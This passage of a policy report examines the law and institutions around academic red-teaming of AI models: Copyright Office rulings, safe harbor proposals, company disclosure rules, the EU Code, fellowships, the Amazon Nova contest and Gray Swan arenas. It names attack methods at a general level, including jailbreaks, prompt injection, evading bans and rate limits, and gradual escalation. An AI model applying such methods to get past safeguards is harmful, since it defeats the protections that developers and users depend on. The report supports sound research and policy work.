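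The supporters lost. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the refusal on October 25. However, the Copyright Office refused partly because it thought researchers did not need an exemption. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three techniques that the Office said did not by themselves violate Section 1201:

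- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests

The article was written by supporters of the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification, so they had a reason to present the result as a win. It does seem to be one for most of the work that university groups do. An exemption would have expired after three years unless renewed, while the Office's interpretation of the law has no end date. But a court can disagree with that interpretation, whereas it would have to apply an exemption.

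The clarification also covers only one law. Suppose a company bans a student for a jailbreak study, and she opens a new account to finish it. The Copyright Office doesn't think she has broken a digital lock. But she has probably breached the terms of service again, and she is now using a system after its owner told her to stop, which is when a CFAA claim is most plausible. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for reports of ways to evade a ban, so its staff may be watching for it.

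The refusal matters most for researchers who need to break encryption. An existing exemption lets them do this for good-faith security research under certain conditions, but according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Section 1201 probably still prohibits it for AI research with other aims. If a manufacturer ships an encrypted model on a phone, a university group would face much less legal risk unlocking it to look for security holes than to look for racial bias.

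In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office received four petitions to renew the security research exemption. In October 2026 it announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

The Copyright Office has sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes and will take comments on them until March 22, 2027. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions classes on captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. The deadline for new petitions was August 24, so if none of the ten classes covers AI trustworthiness research, supporters of an exemption for it will have to wait for the next round.

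Gayed also quotes the Office as confirming that an existing exemption allows nonprofit academic researchers to break digital locks to compile AI training data. The exemption could help a university group build a dataset, but it doesn't protect anyone who tests a company's model.

### Content that is illegal to have

US law gives academics no general permission to create or keep child sexual abuse material for research. Prosecutors must show that a person knew what they had, but good intentions do not protect a researcher who did. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for some kinds of content can be illegal in certain places, even for red teaming, particularly with image and video generators.

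The company can't remove this risk as it can the others, because its promise not to sue doesn't stop the government from prosecuting. FLARE-AI refuses reports involving this material for the same reason.

The safe harbor paper doesn't describe a researcher who was prosecuted for testing a model in this way. That may be because researchers avoid the subject. If so, the law is working as intended, but outsiders can't check for one of the most serious failures an image generator can have. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create legal protection for responsible tests. In November 2025, the UK government announced a narrower plan to let designated AI developers and child-protection organizations test whether models could produce such images. A university group would need to be designated or work with a designated organization.

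### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises, the first of which is a legal safe harbor. A company would agree not to bring legal action against anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat their tests as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

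The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account. A promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose experiment stops when an automated system locks them out. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer a proper appeal and restore accounts suspended by mistake. It would also agree not to restrict research just because the results might hurt it.

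Researchers would have duties in return. They would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or making it worse for other users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies

Both promises would cover testing for any behavior that the usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and misinformation as well as security flaws. This would have been a big change, because when the group compared seven companies in early 2024, most of the legal protection they offered was for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account.

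| Company | Legal protection for testers | Gives reasons for enforcement | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, plus academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Google | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Allows adversarial tests, but makes no explicit legal promise | No | No |
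| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

(The paper's text credits Google with a safe harbor for security research, but its own comparison shows none.)

Having a process on paper didn't necessarily help. Midjourney offered appeals and was still the company that suspended researchers most often.

The group worried most that Anthropic's and Meta's policies gave each company "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher could follow every rule, publish findings that embarrassed the company, and then learn that the protection had never applied. The group wanted a standard that researchers could rely on in court.

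An open letter accompanied the paper's release on March 5, 2024, and more than 350 people signed it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which had earlier proposed a similar safe harbor for research on social media, published the announcement. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research.

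OpenAI changed its policy in response to the proposal before the proposal was public. After seeing an early draft, the company extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The evidence is the researchers' own account, so this case belongs with changes that someone observes after a private report. It is a strong example of these because the new wording matches what the researchers had asked for, and few other people were asking. But OpenAI changed a legal promise, not a safeguard, and the researchers still found the scope of the promise ambiguous.

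### Objections to a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on what people do, and that anyone who relies on it should have to justify their conduct afterward, so attackers could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. A criminal who gets a model to write malware and then uses it would have broken the rules and would get no protection. Companies could still enforce their policies against misuse, and anything already illegal would stay illegal.

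This works well for lawsuits, because a court looks at events after they have happened. It works less well for account bans. A company that sees someone asking detailed questions about a pathogen has to decide within hours whether to cut them off, and finding out a year later that the person wasn't a researcher would be of little use. The technical safe harbor therefore needs some way to identify researchers early.

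Checking whether each applicant can be trusted with dangerous requests would take a company far more work than handing out research credits. The group proposes letting universities, nonprofits or government bodies do the checking. A company could give a university API keys, and the university would approve its researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. If suspicious requests came from one key, the company would know whom to contact. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

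Universities already review experiments on people, so many have some of the necessary staff and habits. But a university responsible for misuse might be more cautious than the company would have been, and its lawyers might reject the most useful projects. Hobbyists and students at small colleges could also be left out. The paper warns that companies might pick only a few partners or exclude organizations that criticize them.

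A more modest version would leave the decision to the company but make it fairer. Researchers would register their plans in advance, and anyone who was suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. A dated plan describing, for example, 200 harmful requests and how the researcher would store the answers would help the company distinguish a study from an attack. The plan would also make it hard for the company to claim later that it hadn't understood the research.

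Longpre and colleagues argue that researchers need legal protection even when companies offer access programs, because those companies choose who gets in. Researchers believed that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances, and rejected applicants often heard nothing. Programs introduced since then mostly support the group's position, because they rarely exempt researchers from the usage policy.

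### Company policies by 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer more official ways to test their models than they did in 2024, but mostly to people they have chosen. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. They apply to join, and OpenAI decides who works on what. Some members may contribute only five to ten hours a year. A doctoral student can learn a lot from this, but it is contract work on questions the company chooses.

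Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test its systems solely to find a vulnerability they can report. They may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that the vulnerability exists. This limit makes sense for ordinary software, where a researcher who has read one stranger's file has proved the flaw exists and shouldn't read a thousand more. It fits jailbreak research badly, because one harmful answer shows that a jailbreak can work but not how often. Measuring that might take 20 attempts at each of 200 requests, and under a strict reading, every attempt after the first success would be unnecessary.

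In the policy, Anthropic also says that it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is much better than its biology bounty, which requires permanent secrecy. But Anthropic's only program open to everyone is its unpaid one for cyber jailbreaks. Researchers on other subjects still need a place in a bounty or a personal exemption.

Researchers can report jailbreaks through feedback channels at Google and Meta and a safety email address at xAI, but these don't give them permission to look for jailbreaks. Legal protection has improved for people who apply and are accepted, but someone who buys API access and starts testing is not much better protected than in 2024.

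On January 20, 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, intended as a standard promise for the whole industry (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it authorizes good-faith AI testing and agrees not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy had made security researchers comfortable but didn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne sells testing services, so it would benefit commercially if more companies invited researchers to test their systems.

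The framework resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. Its usefulness depends on who adopts it, and CyberScoop's report on the launch named no AI company that had. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check for it before they start testing. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate to adopt the framework because it already runs its bounties through HackerOne.

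People could still disagree about what counts as good faith. HackerOne's guidance for its existing safe harbor for security research excludes extortion, and HackerOne tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline and refers both sides to common best practices if they can't agree. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, while AI researchers still argue about basic questions, such as whether to publish a working prompt. Referring to best practices would therefore settle fewer disputes in AI research.

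### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The European Union's written rules go further than those of the United States. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

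Under Measure 3.5 of that chapter, companies with the most capable models must give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market
- the model's reasoning text, if it has any
- the version with the fewest safeguards

For years, university researchers have wanted access to models' full reasoning text and to versions with fewer safeguards, but companies have mostly limited that access to themselves and a few chosen partners.

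The measure also prohibits legal or technical retaliation, including lawsuits and account bans, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. That is much shorter than the 90 days researchers often agree to, although the company can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk worse.

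The weakness of this protection is that it covers only evaluators the company selects. The company must publish its selection criteria, but the Code does not specify how many evaluators would be adequate. A student who buys ordinary API access and tests a model without being selected does not get this protection. Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, anyone could earn protection by following the rules.

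Appendix 3.5 separately requires companies to bring in independent evaluators as part of assessing a model's risks. These evaluators need expertise in the subject, experience with testing models and good information security. A university lab with a biologist and a secure server might qualify, but a doctoral student working alone almost certainly would not. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody suitable. Companies could use the second exception as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation, since few university groups have all the required skills and a company can set a demanding standard for security.

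Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code, so a company that excluded academics could argue that it had met its legal duties another way. Signatories have to publish their selection criteria, so researchers can check part of their compliance themselves. A university group that meets those criteria and is still rejected would have specific evidence to show the Commission.

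## Students, competitions, funding and independence

Students do much of the work in university attack research, but nobody appears to have counted how much. First authorship gives a rough idea, because machine-learning papers usually list the person who did the most work first. Here are the first authors of 11 well-known attacks covered so far, all from papers with at least one university author:

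| Attack | First author | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Computed suffixes (2023) | Andy Zou | Doctoral student, Carnegie Mellon |
| *Jailbroken* (2023) | Alexander Wei | Doctoral student, Berkeley |
| Translation into rare languages (2023) | Zheng-Xin Yong | Doctoral student, Brown |
| PAIR (2023) | Patrick Chao | Doctoral student, Pennsylvania |
| Fine-tuning away refusals (2023) | Xiangyu Qi | Doctoral student, Princeton |
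| Leaked token scores (2024) | Matthew Finlayson | Doctoral student, Southern California |
| *Imprompter* (2024) | Xiaohan Fu | Doctoral student, UC San Diego |
| Memorized training data (2023) | Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind |
| Recovered last layer (2024) | Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind |
| Indirect prompt injection (2023) | Kai Greshake | Saarland University and a security company |
| Calendar invitation (2025) | Ben Nassi | Academic past the doctorate |

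Seven of the 11 first authors were doctoral students. With only 11 papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 85% even if the sample were random, and a list of well-known papers is not random. Counting only first authors can also miss students' work. Javier Rando, for example, ran the fine-tuning experiments in the 2025 paper on memorized text while on a doctoral fellowship, but Nasr is its first author.

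The most substantial repairs followed the attacks on memorized data, the last layer, Gemini's calendar and Le Chat. Only the Le Chat attack had a student as first author. I would not conclude much from four cases, but a plausible reason is that most of the student-led papers were about jailbreaks, which companies find hard to patch no matter who reports them.

Students mainly contribute time. Someone has to read hundreds of model answers and work out why an attack that worked one day failed the next, and few professors can spend a month on that. A doctoral student in the United States typically has five or six years, so an idea can fail for most of a year without ending the project.

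### Fellowships outside the university

People can apply to a mentored program to do this work without a doctorate or during one. MATS, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, pairs its fellows with experienced researchers. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, nearly twice the 63 participants of winter 2023–24. By MATS's count, 48% of that earlier group were working toward a degree. Rich Barton-Cooper was at MATS when he found the universal jailbreak that he later withheld.

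Anthropic and OpenAI run their own programs:

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, with possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 4 months | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 |
| Places | 120 in summer 2026 | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Not announced |
| Stipend | $19,200 in winter 2027, plus housing and food | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week |
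| Computing budget | $24,000 in winter 2027 | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Output | More than 215 publications in four years | Over 65% of fellows have published | A paper, benchmark or dataset due by the end |

(OpenAI's own announcement mentions a stipend without giving the amount. The figures come from Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*.)

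None of this funding includes access to the internals of the companies' models. OpenAI (2026) promises its fellows API credits and mentors but rules out access to internal systems. Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use public APIs and open-source models. A fellow studying jailbreaks therefore has roughly the same access as a paying customer, but with a far bigger budget and a mentor who knows more. At 6.8 cents per attempt, $15,000 a month pays for about 220,000 attempts on a flagship model.

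The programs strongly influence which questions newcomers study. In the biggest MATS group, Anthropic hosts a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week, then state their preferences. Whoever pitched the chosen project usually becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions on it. Fellows can pitch ideas too, but newcomers will probably choose a project that a researcher pitched. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind each supplied many MATS mentors and OpenAI supplied one.

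Short programs may also favor research that can be finished quickly. Four months is enough time to build a benchmark or test a new attack, but it leaves little time to develop a theory of why refusals fail.

One fellow's project had a clear effect on a product. Anthropic writes that the fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and that this became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it puts on models that might help people make weapons. This is the strongest kind of evidence on the scale, but Anthropic paid for and supervised the project, so it is weak evidence of what happens when an outsider sends in a finding uninvited.

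### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Amazon has paid universities to attack and defend the same model. Its first Nova AI Challenge began in January 2025 with ten teams. Five built programs that attacked AI coding assistants, and five built assistants that had to withstand the attacks. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*.

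*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's rules. Every defender started from an eight-billion-parameter coding model that Amazon had built for the contest. Amazon kept the model from the attackers, so they had only black-box access. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with each defender, for a total of 5,000 across all teams, with at most five prompts per conversation. The attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote insecure Python code or helped with a cyberattack. A scanning program checked for insecure code. If it found none, three security experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with an attack.

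Simple win rates would have been easy to game. An attacker could repeat one trick 200 times, and a defender could refuse everything. Amazon therefore used these scores:

attacker's score = success rate × diversity of the successful attacks

defender's score = defense rate × (usefulness)⁴

Usefulness compares the team's assistant with the original model on harmless tasks and cannot exceed 1. The score multiplies the share of conversations defended by usefulness to the fourth power, so refusing too much lowers it sharply. In the first tournament, one team defended 87.1% of its conversations but kept only 74.7% of the model's usefulness, so it scored 27.1. Another team defended just 50.3% but lost no usefulness, so it scored 50.3.

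Adding up the published results gives this picture:

| Out of 5,000 conversations | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Help with a cyberattack | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Average usefulness | 90% | 97% | 98% |

The defenders learned to refuse malicious requests while becoming more useful, but they made no lasting progress on insecure code. Sahai and colleagues have a convincing explanation. A model can recognize a request for malware and decline it, but a request for an ordinary web form is legitimate, so the model has to make the code secure as it writes it.

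Attackers in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge did best when they began with harmless requests and introduced the malicious purpose gradually. The winning attack team, from Purdue, also had its program ask the assistant why it had refused and then look for gaps in the explanation. Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) names two doctoral students as the team's leaders. A doctoral student also led the runner-up, from NOVA University Lisbon, according to CMU Portugal's *Team RedTWIZ Wins 2nd Place in Global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. The University of Illinois won among the defenders, ahead of the Czech Technical University. Each winning team got $250,000 and each runner-up $100,000, split among its members.

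Defenders trained on the attacks from the previous round, so an attacker who did well in one tournament often did worse in the next. The format unintentionally gave teams a reason to save their best methods for the final, when a sponsor looking for flaws would want to see them early. Sahai and colleagues suggest more frequent tournaments and a ranking averaged over several of them.

Xiangyu Zhang, the Purdue team's faculty adviser, praised Amazon for providing systems that reflected real-world stakes. The infrastructure fit that description better than the model, which was much smaller than a frontier model and not a commercial product. Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's work on general AI, said the students' strategies would "directly inform" how the company builds its models, but Amazon's announcement does not name a safeguard that changed.

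The 2026 contest moved on to whole web applications, and teams had access to Nova Forge, a service for customizing Amazon's own models, as University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* reports. The official rules from Amazon show what a university accepts along with the money:

- The grant is again $250,000, of which the university may take up to 35% for administration. At least $162,500 is left to support two full-time students and a month of the adviser's salary.
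- Every team must write a technical article detailed enough for others to repeat the work, and Amazon publishes it.
- Teams need Amazon's written approval before they submit any other paper, and must remove whatever Amazon considers confidential or sensitive.
- Amazon owns everything the competing systems output and gets a permanent free license to whatever the teams develop.

These terms are far more open than those of the biology bounties. They would still worry me in an ordinary research grant, since "sensitive" could cover an embarrassing result. The damage is limited because the approval rule applies only to contest work. A team that wanted to criticize Amazon's commercial models could buy access and do so separately.

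### Public red-teaming arenas

Students who are not on a selected team can enter an open contest. Gray Swan runs the best-known ones on a website where anyone can attack anonymized models for prizes. Gray Swan (2025) reports that its month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, and the prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. This makes such contests a very cheap way for a company to collect attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan relaunched the site in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes.

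Companies take part in these contests and use the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes helped design the prompt injection contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). NIST describes a paper based on such data that its AI center wrote with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several companies. OpenAI published Gray Swan's measurements in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and VentureBeat includes Gray Swan in a comparison of the outside testers that major developers use. This is the third kind of evidence on the scale, adoption of a method. It is hard to say how much credit belongs to students, because the arenas do not appear to publish how many participants are students.

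OpenAI also used the prompt injection arena to test whether software could replace the human participants. On an internal copy of the arena, its automated attacker GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people had succeeded in 13%, OpenAI reports. The comparison probably overstates GPT-Red's advantage somewhat, since the people divided their effort among 13 models. Even so, a student who mainly tries variations of a known attack now competes with software that does it better. Students can probably contribute more by finding a kind of attack that nobody has automated, or by testing things a company would rather leave alone.

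### From universities to companies

Many of the people behind the best-known attacks now work for the companies whose models they attacked, or for firms that those companies hire. Of the seven students in the table above, Alexander Wei and Xiangyu Qi went to OpenAI, and Andy Zou co-founded Gray Swan. Javier Rando, who told researchers not to write another jailbreak paper, joined Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini left academia long before he wrote the papers on ChatGPT, although he is often cited as a loss to it. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, spent about seven years at Google and moved to Anthropic in 2025.

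Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor on the suffix team, founded Gray Swan with Zou and another co-author, Matt Fredrikson, who is its chief executive. In August 2024 Kolter joined OpenAI's board, where he has chaired the safety committee, which can delay releases. One of OpenAI's overseers therefore helped to found a company whose test results OpenAI publishes.

There is no sign that this has skewed the results. Claude Opus 4.5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, held up best in the prompt injection contest, and Gray Swan's results for Astra were much less favorable than OpenAI's own. Readers still have to trust people whose interests overlap, and they cannot check the private test questions themselves.

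Pay helps explain why researchers move from universities to companies. A stipend of $3,850 a week comes to about $200,000 over a full year, at least four times what an American doctoral student in computer science typically gets. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time. Some had never planned on an academic career, so not all of these hires are a loss to universities. The shift to industry is clearer across AI as a whole. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

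### Who pays the researchers who stay

Companies fund university research in several ways. The smallest awards are API credits, usually worth $1,000. The ten Nova grants totaled $2.5 million in 2025. In 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling superhuman AI, through a program named after its Superalignment team, which it disbanded about five months later. Such funding is too unpredictable for a professor to rely on when hiring a student for five years.

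Public and philanthropic money is steadier, but it isn't completely separate from the companies. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation set up a $20 million program on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with backers including Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic. A researcher who wanted no link to an AI company would have to turn down much of the available money.

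### Faster repairs or softer criticism

The optimistic view is that these ties get findings into products. A student who joins OpenAI can explain a weakness to the engineers able to fix it, and test the fix with access that no university has. This has happened at Anthropic, whose safeguards use the fellow's method. Employees of Google and OpenAI also co-wrote the paper on the last-layer attack, and both companies changed their APIs. Barton-Cooper, who wrote to xAI from outside, got only an automated reply.

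There is good evidence for the pessimistic view that universities lose the people best able to check the companies' claims, but very little that those who remain become careful about whom they offend. No study appears to have compared how company-funded and independent researchers describe the same flaws, or how people's published work changes after they take a company job.

Individual cases give mixed evidence about independence. OpenAI partly funded the Princeton paper showing that refusal training is only a few tokens deep, a finding that reflected poorly on the industry, but the experiments used Meta's and Google's models. Google employees led the work that got ChatGPT to recite its training data, which also exposed a flaw in a competitor's model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, company researchers broke published defenses instead of their employers' flagship models. None of these choices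 is suspicious by itself, since open-weight models are easier to study and published defenses need testing. Still, company researchers seem freer to publish embarrassing findings about others than about their employers.

Medicine has better data on sponsor influence. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored drug and device studies reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than others. The comparison with AI is imperfect because academics who attack a model want to succeed. A sponsor's influence would more likely affect which model academics attack, how severe a flaw they report, or whether a paper appears at all, which is the hardest effect to measure.

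A student could fairly easily test whether researchers treat their own sponsors more leniently by collecting a few hundred attack papers and recording whose models each one tested and who paid for it. Most papers list their authors' employers, and many disclose grants and credits. However, papers disclose free credits and paid advisory work inconsistently, so the comparison would be incomplete unless journals and conferences required disclosure.
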